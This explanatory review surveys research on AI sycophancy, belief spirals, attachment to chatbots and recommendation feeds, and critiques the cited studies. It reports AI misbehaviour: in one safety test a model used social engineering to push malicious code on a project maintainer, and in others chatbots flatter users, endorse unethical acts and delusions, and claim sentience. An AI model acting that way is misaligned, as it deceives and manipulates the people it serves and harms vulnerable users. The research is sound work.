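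A small average shift can also matter when it applies to many people. If 100 million people used the same chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point, the size of Kalla's covert effect, would amount to a million people, enough to decide a close referendum. But the chatbot would have to push everyone in the same direction, and Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. Rival chatbots with different slants could also cancel out some of the effect.

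An average of 0.034 SD also doesn't rule out large changes in a few people. The average would be the same if 2% of users moved by 1.7 SD and everyone else stayed where they were. With about 1,000 people per group, this would widen the spread of answers too little for a standard comparison to detect reliably. Researchers would need a larger trial, or repeated measurements of the people who appeared to have moved most.

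The average effect across people is the wrong measure for harms that require persuading only one person. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute also lists reports of extremists using AI in recruitment and of state-linked groups using it to create false identities, but cautions that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is.

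Kalla's trial also tested only the effect of a chatbot arguing against people's views. Such a chatbot has to overcome people's existing reasons and whatever they hear from like-minded friends. Eight weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them could have a different effect, but the trial didn't measure it.

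## Do agreeable chatbots strengthen the views people already hold?

Chatbots that researchers set up to flatter people can make political opinions more extreme and more certain, at least immediately after a short conversation. Ordinary chatbots also lean towards the user's view, but in the broadest experiment so far they moved people away from their initial leaning, and a three-week trial found no increase in certainty. The most alarming evidence comes from a few severe cases, which can't show how common such harm is.

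### How agreement can feed on itself

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts, can create a feedback loop. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their employer may be spying on them. The chatbot replies that the suspicion is reasonable and lists some signs that fit it. The user becomes more confident and makes a stronger claim, and the chatbot agrees with that too.

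How much the user should learn from each reply depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the chance that the chatbot would agree if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would agree if the claim were false. The user multiplies their current odds by this ratio. Suppose they start at 20% confidence, which is odds of 1 to 4, and assume that the chatbot agrees with 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Each agreeing reply then has a ratio of 1.5. After ten of them:

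odds = 1/4 × 1.5^10 ≈ 14.4, or 94% confidence

If the chatbot would agree whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the user's confidence should stay at 20%. If it agrees automatically 60% of the time and otherwise judges the claim as accurately as the user assumes, the correct ratio is 0.84 / 0.76, or about 1.1. Ten agreeing replies should then raise the user's confidence to about 40%, or less if they mostly repeat one another.

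A chatbot can have the same effect through its choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, compare a source that draws evidence from the world with one that draws the evidence you would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true. They prove that, with the second source, individuals become increasingly certain while the average belief across many users stays where it started. If 100 people each gave a claim a 20% chance, about 20 would end up sure that it is true and 80 sure that it is false, so their average confidence would still be 20%.

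Batista and Griffiths tested this on people by asking 557 participants to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of a narrower one, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1.

| How GPT-5.1 chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
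|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The unmodified model performed much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. But it raised confidence only slightly, and most of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from the random examples, which showed people that their guesses were wrong. In the random group, 16% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. A number puzzle is also very different from a political or religious belief, which people usually have other reasons to hold.

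### A simulated spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the loop over 100 rounds in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each round, a user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random and reports it correctly, while a sycophantic one gives the reply that best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make up a fact.

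The user starts at 50%, updates their odds perfectly and assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies their odds by 1.5 in favor of one answer or the other, as in the spying example. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" when the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer, which happens once the replies supporting it outnumber those opposing it by 12.

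Fewer than 1% of users spiral with an impartial chatbot, compared with half of users when every reply is sycophantic. A calculation from the same settings puts the share who spiral at about 30% when half the replies are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of their replies.

These rates depend heavily on the user's initial belief. If the user gives the false answer a 20% chance instead of 50%, the same calculation gives a rate of only about 2%, because the user mostly tells the chatbot the true answer and the chatbot agrees. Someone who starts at 1% almost never spirals. The simulation therefore better explains how people might settle an open question wrongly than how they come to believe something outlandish. Real users may mention only their suspicion, as in the spying example, which makes a spiral more likely. But unlike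 the simulated user, who hears only from the chatbot, they also hear from friends and newspapers.

Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. Stopping the chatbot from making things up made spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them. A truthful chatbot with two facts to choose from can still find one that supports the false answer 64% of the time. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, especially when it flattered them so often that they could easily tell. These informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

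Real people don't always become suspicious when they notice flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users took a chatbot less seriously when it always agreed with them, while others accepted its agreement or even liked it.

### What happens to real opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their attitude and their certainty before being randomly assigned to a chatbot. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one, which challenged people's beliefs, had the opposite effect.

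One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A polite chatbot that gives only evidence for the user's opinion could therefore strengthen that opinion more than a chatbot that heavily praises the user.

People rated the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. They probably discounted some of what the disagreeable chatbots told them, which would limit how far a chatbot can correct its users. But they didn't dismiss all of it, since their attitudes still became less extreme.

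Sycophancy also affects how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models endorsed 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in the study's 2025 preprint, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

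The other version didn't endorse people's actions in this way, so the difference between the groups may combine the effects of hearing agreement and hearing criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, instead used a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Blame isn't the same as willingness to make up, but the result suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the chatbot that withheld approval.

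Neither comparison shows what would have happened without a chatbot, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that had no conversation. Its 1,500 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market, dividing a sum with a stranger or stating support for a public policy. Before each decision, all participants said which way they were leaning. Those in the other groups then discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic.

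The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people with opposite initial leanings by 0.22 SD, compared with the group without a chatbot. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but even the more sycophantic version didn't push people further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its bias, and people did become more accurate, by 0.12 SD, on tasks with a right answer. For example, a person who has thought of only one side can still learn from a reply that gives five arguments for their view and three against.

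In its first replies, their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, so the result probably isn't due to an unusually balanced model. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than others did. The result may not apply to firmly held beliefs, because participants had only just read about each problem when they stated a leaning. Someone with years of commitment to a cause may take more notice of arguments that support it. However, Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, and only some effects of models instructed to agree or disagree.

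All these conversations were short. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial that split 1,364 Americans into four groups, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over time, and people with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than those with the neutral one. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person, although Rathje and colleagues did find that sycophancy affected this comparison.

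This is evidence against the idea that agreement steadily makes people more sure of themselves. However, the study doesn't fully test the loop, because participants picked from 16 topics, so many of them probably didn't keep discussing the same belief over the three weeks, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

People's judgements can become more biased even without flattery. In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot found that interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other humans did (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024). They attribute this partly to AI systems exaggerating biases and partly to how people perceive AI. A fixed bias in an AI would push all its users the same way, whereas sycophancy pushes people towards whatever they already think.

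### The model moves too

A user who sees a chatbot change its position may think they have won the argument. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how both participants and the chatbot changed position, using 266 people and 50 controversial topics. They told GPT-4o to start from the position opposite to each participant's, and the two debated for at least ten minutes. Some participants debated a personalised version that was given their background and earlier opinions. A control group read a single opposing statement instead.

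| Group | Average change in the person's opinion (5-point scale) | Average change in the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated with a chatbot changed their views by only 0.12 to 0.18 points more than those who read a statement, and neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot's stated position shifted much further, usually from firm opposition towards neutrality. Participants noticed that the gap between their views and the chatbot's had narrowed, but underestimated by how much.

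The small change in people's views doesn't show that chatbots fail to persuade, because the control group also read a case against their view, and the measure counts movement in either direction, including noise. The result also doesn't show what happens when a chatbot starts out agreeing with the person.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides. The model moved 0.29 points further when personalised, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.62, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the model shifts towards users' views is much stronger than the evidence that personalisation increases that shift.

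Models can also change position when no human is involved. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate each other on moral dilemmas and safety questions. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Most models changed less after reading long political texts. If a model has memory across sessions, such changes could carry over into later conversations.

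Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of such memory at MIT and Penn State. They collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person was at fault. They compared each model's replies when it had no background, a student's full chat history, or a short profile summarising that history.

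| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 pp | +45 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 pp | +33 pp |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 pp | +16 pp |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 pp | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the whole history did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than anything the model knows about the user. Conversations unrelated to the student also made some models more agreeable, including Llama 4 Scout, which became 15 points more agreeable. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that Jain thinks the length of a conversation may sometimes matter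 more than its content.

Models mirrored students' political views only when they could infer those views. In a survey, students rated how closely each model's explanations of policy reflected their own views. When a model had a very accurate picture of the student, the ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a 4-point scale.

Memory could strengthen this feedback loop over months, because the chatbot may agree more as it learns about the user. GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable in this way, so developers can build models that avoid the problem. However, Jain and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, and nobody has yet shown that memory makes users' opinions more extreme.

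### Rare severe cases

A few people have lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who first used a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, according to the users or their families. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters in about 78% of checks. Users showed signs of delusion in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in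 more than 70% of theirs, described users or their ideas as having great significance in 37.5%, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%.

These logs show that chatbots can repeatedly endorse a delusion that a friend might have questioned, but not that the endorsement caused the delusion. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, and their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what someone has just said, which is common in harmless conversations. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already attached to a chatbot may both write them and stay longer.

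We also can't tell from the logs how often this happens. Many participants came from a support group, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample contains only severe cases. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases. That is about one for every three million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, but it isn't a usable rate because many cases probably never reach the organisation, and some of these people might have become deluded without a chatbot. Delusions about technology are much older than AI, and Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

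Harm this rare would not show up in an ordinary trial. If one user in 10,000 moved 3 SD towards a delusion and nobody else changed, the average shift would be 0.0003 SD, about a hundredth of the covert effect in Kalla's eight-week trial. Among 900 million users, one in 10,000 is still 90,000 people. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had roughly 350 people in each group, so even if nobody using the sycophantic chatbot had become deluded, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 120.

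A company could measure the rate much better by making its chatbot less sycophantic for a random share of users and comparing how many in each group later had a crisis. If the normal rate were 1 in 10,000 and the change halved it, the company would need about 470,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could recruit that many people, but the largest chatbot companies could. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs.

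## Does regular use change how much people prefer AI to other people?

Regular personal conversations with an AI seem to make people more willing to discuss their problems with one, although most would still choose to talk to a human as well. In a month-long trial with OpenAI, the share of people who would talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 32% to 43% among those who had personal conversations with ChatGPT. It stayed at about 20% among those who discussed impersonal subjects. It is harder to tell whether people also become attached to AI or less content with other people, because few trials include a group that uses no AI.

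### Choosing an AI over a person

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) first reports a test of the effect of a single conversation. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked with a person.

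Most of that gap of about 25 points comes from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger once they had tried it. The share who wanted to talk to an AI fell by 17 points, from 62.2%, among people who talked with a human, and rose by only 2 points, from 67.7%, among those who talked with an AI. The people who talked with a human found their partner much less judgmental than they had expected. A third group that answered both questions without having a conversation would show how much each kind of partner changed people's choices.

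Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants marked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could mark both an AI and a human.

| Topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Change in choosing a human |
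|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 pp |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 pp |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 pp |

Personal conversations raised the share choosing AI by about 13 percentage points compared with impersonal ones, and letting people choose the topic raised it by about 11. All three groups used ChatGPT, so these figures measure the effect of conversation topic, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

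The groups already differed on day 1, when random assignment should have made them similar. If they were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. This may be because the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have been more likely to leave the personal group than the impersonal one. The researchers adjusted for participants' first answers, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

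*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports other results from the same trial of the same 981 people, so the two papers count as one dataset. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. The personal group ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the free-choice group, even though its preference for AI had risen at least as much, which suggests that people can be willing to discuss a problem with an AI without needing one.

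Preferences also depend heavily on who the human is. In the short experiments, about two thirds of people initially preferred an AI to a stranger. In the month-long trial, where "human" could mean a friend or partner, 25% chose an AI on day 1 and 82% chose a human.

### Closeness that grows in every group

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, in 4,960 conversations of 15 to 20 minutes. One version had summaries of earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information in advance.

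Closeness to the chatbot rose in all three groups. With the unpersonalised version, it rose by 0.15 points per session, from an average of around 4. The total rise from the first session to the fifth was 0.6 points, or about a third of a standard deviation by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. Perceived usefulness rose by 0.14 points per session. People also reported more intimate conversations as the week went on.

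Personalisation can't explain these trends, because they also appeared in the group without it. Closeness rose by 0.03 points more per session with the memory version than with the unpersonalised one, and by 0.02 points less with the questionnaire version. Neither difference was statistically significant, although participants clearly noticed the personalisation. Closeness rose by about 0.7 points in total with the memory version, so a company that tested only that version might have credited the memory feature for the whole rise. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 SD, so personalisation could still have a smaller effect, or one that takes longer than five days to appear.

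The rise in closeness across groups doesn't clearly show that repeated use made people feel closer to the chatbot. Participants may have grown used to the questions, or later topics may have invited more personal conversations. A group without AI would be an awkward comparison, since its members would have no chatbot to feel close to. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to one session or five and measure everyone's closeness to the chatbot on the same day.

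After five days, participants' answers to the trial's questions about social norms were more accepting of friendship with chatbots (up 0.47 points) and of telling chatbots intimate information (up 0.74). Some of this increase may have come from answering the same questions twice. Comparing these answers with those of a group that didn't use AI would be a good way to check.

Akbulut and colleagues also conclude that people became less comfortable asking humans for advice, except in the questionnaire group. But their main estimate compares people's comfort with humans to their comfort with chatbots at the end of the study, adjusted for their initial comfort. Growing comfort with chatbots could produce the same result even if comfort with humans did not fall.

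### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can rise while the other falls. Someone might enjoy a chatbot less each week as its jokes become familiar, yet open it more often because a quiet evening has become a cue to do so.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in about 2,000 British adults. For four weeks, participants talked with a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday about either their emotional lives or British politics. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers, to its internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion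 and tried to build a relationship, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

| Measure (0–100) | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 per week overall |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 per week overall |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

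Over time, people found the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, which narrowed the gap between them. A developer who tested both styles in a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people prefer warmth in the long run.

The evidence for growing attachment is less clear. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were finished "this week". Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were losing the model for good and not just for the weekend. Sadness may therefore have jumped at the prospect of losing access instead of building up steadily. Sadness was still higher on average with the warm models, and the ending alone can't explain that difference because everyone lost access.

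Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness rose while their liking fell. This doesn't estimate how many people became dependent, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend and so includes people who changed very little. The last week also raised many participants' sadness. Comparing randomly assigned groups is more informative. Warm models produced this pattern in about one more person in 23 (4 percentage points) than cold models did. Emotional conversations with a warm model produced it in one more person in 11 than political conversations with a cold model did.

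Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the model was moderately warm, and the warmest version put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little below that level of warmth. Giving the model memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the AI. A month later, having talked with a warm model made no detectable difference to their intention to seek AI companionship. This is only weak evidence that attachment requires repeated use, because the daily users answered right after their last conversation, and the effect in them might also have faded after a month without one.

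The month of using warm models also raised people's ratings of whether AI is really conscious and can feel by 4.9 points, although most still thought it was not. But warm models had no measurable benefit for emotional health compared with cold models (difference 0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This interval rules out all but very small average effects within a month. Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, didn't differ significantly either.

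### Satisfaction with friends and family

In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had 12 conversations with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral chatbot (a difference of 0.20 SD). The sycophantic chatbot group didn't spend less time with other people, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them.

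Participants still preferred asking friends and family for advice over asking AI, but the sycophantic chatbot reduced this preference by 0.37 points (0.19 SD). The reduction appeared early and persisted, with no sign that it kept growing over the weeks of use.

The researchers suggest that a chatbot which makes people feel understood with little effort raises the standard by which they judge everyone else. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI, but the gap was 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one. The smaller gap fits this explanation but can't prove it, because people who were already becoming dissatisfied with their friends might also have felt better understood by the chatbot.

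The trial included a group without AI, but its members answered surveys only at the start and end, while the other participants rated their social satisfaction weekly. The published comparison is between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, so it shows that their effects differed, but not whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

Changes in the feeling of being understood differed between trials. In the sycophancy trial, it grew over three weeks with both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial it fell after the first week. Their participants first rated it at the end of that week, so the researchers could have missed an early rise like the one in the DeepMind trial. A missed early rise can't fully explain the difference, since the rise in the sycophancy trial lasted much longer. The trials also used different models and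 topics.

### Novelty, habit and heavy users

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. Once a week for four weeks, participants talked with a plain chatbot and rated it on the scales they had used for their own companion. Among the 110 people who took part in week 1, attachment to the plain chatbot was 0.30 points lower on a 7-point scale than attachment to their own companion. The gap grew to 0.79 in week 2 and shrank to 0.24 by week 4.

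Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop within a month, even with a generic chatbot. But novelty may have raised the first ratings, and only 84 people remained in week 4. If those who felt least attached had left, average attachment would have recovered without anyone growing closer to the chatbot. People's feelings about their own companion also strongly predicted how they rated the generic chatbot, so much of their attachment may have carried over. In week 4, the chatbot still scored 0.81 points lower than their own companion on a measure of how close and irreplaceable it felt.

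Very different processes can produce the same average curve. Suppose closeness to a chatbot rises from 50 to 55 points in a month:

- Daily use may have become a habit, with everyone growing 5 points closer and likely to continue.
- People may have been stiff with an unfamiliar chatbot at first. Once that novelty wears off, the rise stops.
- Half the users may have started at 40 and half at 60. If two thirds of the first half quit, the average of those who remain is 55, even though nobody changed.

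In the month-long OpenAI trial, average use ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after adjusting for their answers at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ended in week two might talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier by week four, and adjusting for their starting answers wouldn't account for the breakup. MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* also notes that lonely people may be more likely to seek emotional bonds with a chatbot.

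On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during that trial. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

Randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, such as 5 or 30 minutes a day, would address the problem that heavy users may have differed from light users from the start, provided researchers kept surveying people who stopped. Replacing the chatbot with an unfamiliar one after a month would help separate habit from novelty, since the daily routine would stay the same. Researchers would also need to survey people again some weeks after they stopped. None of these trials did that for regular users, so it is unknown how long a preference for AI lasts without continued use.

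## Do recommendation algorithms change what people like and believe?

Recommendation algorithms strongly affect what people see and choose, but experiments lasting up to three months have found small or no measurable changes in opinions. In the clearest case, seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (SD). That is about a third of the effect of one conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot in Kalla's trial.

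### What clicks can't show

The number of times a person clicks on a topic depends on how often the platform shows it and how often the person clicks when they see it. Suppose a reader opens 20 sports stories in March and 40 in June:

| | Sports stories shown | Share opened | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| June, if the platform shows more sport | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| June, if the reader now commutes by train and wants short articles | 200 | 20% | 40 |
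| June, if the reader has come to like sport more | 200 | 20% | 40 |

In one of these histories the platform changed what it showed, in another the reader's behaviour changed, and in the last the reader's taste changed. An analyst can't tell them apart from clicks alone. If the platform also records what it showed, the analyst can identify the case where it showed more sport, but still can't distinguish the commuter from the new sports fan.

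The share of recommended stories that a reader opens can also mislead, because the algorithm chooses which stories to show. When it doubles the amount of sport, it probably adds stories that suit the reader less well, so the share of sport stories opened should fall if the reader's taste hasn't changed. If that share stays at 10%, the reader may have become keener on sport. Readers also can't click on stories the platform never showed them, a problem known as exposure bias.

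*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in an influential study of 349 YouTube channels and nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment on "alt-right" channels later. YouTube's recommendations may have led them to those channels, or they may have already been moving that way and searched for the channels themselves. Comments also don't show whether watching the videos changed anyone's opinions.

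To separate these explanations, researchers can randomly vary what people see and then put the same questions to everyone.

### Fifty comics in two orders

In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), Leqi, Zhou and colleagues tested an assumption behind many recommendation algorithms that a person's enjoyment of each kind of item stays fixed while the algorithm learns about it. They paid American crowdworkers to read 50 comics from five series in less than half an hour and rate each from 1 to 9.

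The analysis included 316 people, most of whom chose their own comics or received them from a learning algorithm. The test of fixed preferences used the other 78. All 78 read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and read the comics within each series in the same order. Forty of them rotated through the series, reading one comic from each before returning to the first. The other 38 finished each series before starting the next.

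For each series, the researchers subtracted the block group's average rating from the rotation group's. If enjoyment were fixed, the differences would be close to zero.

| Series | Everyone | Light comic readers | Daily comic readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | +0.57 | +1.48 | −0.66 |
| Political (conservative) | +0.45 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
| Family | +0.29 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | +0.13 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
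| Office | +0.05 | +0.55 | −0.65 |

The largest overall difference was 0.57 points, for the liberal political series (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). After correcting for testing five series, Leqi and colleagues count the first three as significant at a 10% threshold. With the same correction, only the two political series would be significant at the usual 5%.

Satiation, a fall in enjoyment with repetition, may explain why light readers liked every series less in blocks, and why the gap between the two orders grew during the session. Sensitisation, a response that grows with repetition, might explain why daily readers preferred blocks, although they may simply have enjoyed getting used to one cartoonist's style. For the office series, the two groups' reactions almost cancelled out, so looking only at the average would have hidden the effect of order.

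The published interval is probably too narrow. Leqi and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual ratings, as if ten ratings from one person came from ten people. But one person's ratings are related, since some people rate everything generously. Judging by the spread of participants' total scores, the margin of error for one series should be about 0.5 points or more, so the true difference for the liberal series could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1, and might even be zero. The paper describes a significance test that shuffled participants rather than individual ratings, which should avoid the problem, but the test's p-values match the narrow intervals almost exactly.

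The result for light readers is more reliable. Their average difference across the five series was 0.94 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 by the same rough calculation. But this result comes from 45 people, and the researchers split the sample by reading habits to explore their main result.

If people enjoy the same comics more in one order than in another, their enjoyment isn't fixed. This refutes the assumption, but it doesn't show a lasting change in taste. Nobody asked the participants to rate more comics the next day, and someone who is tired of a series after ten in a row may enjoy it again next week.

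General boredom could also have affected the ratings, since few people normally read 50 comics in one sitting. In the block order, participants had already read 40 comics when they reached the last series. But if boredom were the only cause, the series read first should have scored higher in blocks than in rotation, and overall no series did.

Order may also affect how well people remember their own tastes. When asked whether they had given a comic at least 5 points, participants who read in blocks were right 58% of the time, compared with 69% for the rotation group and about 50% for guessing.

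### Large changes in exposure, little change in opinion

Some critics of social media, including former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, have suggested replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election by giving some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first.

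These users spent much less time on the platforms. Guess and colleagues also found that the users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the change of feed had no significant effect on affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party). *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that the researchers measured this between two weeks and three months after the start.

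In the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020 (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). For a random part of this sample, they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity, affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

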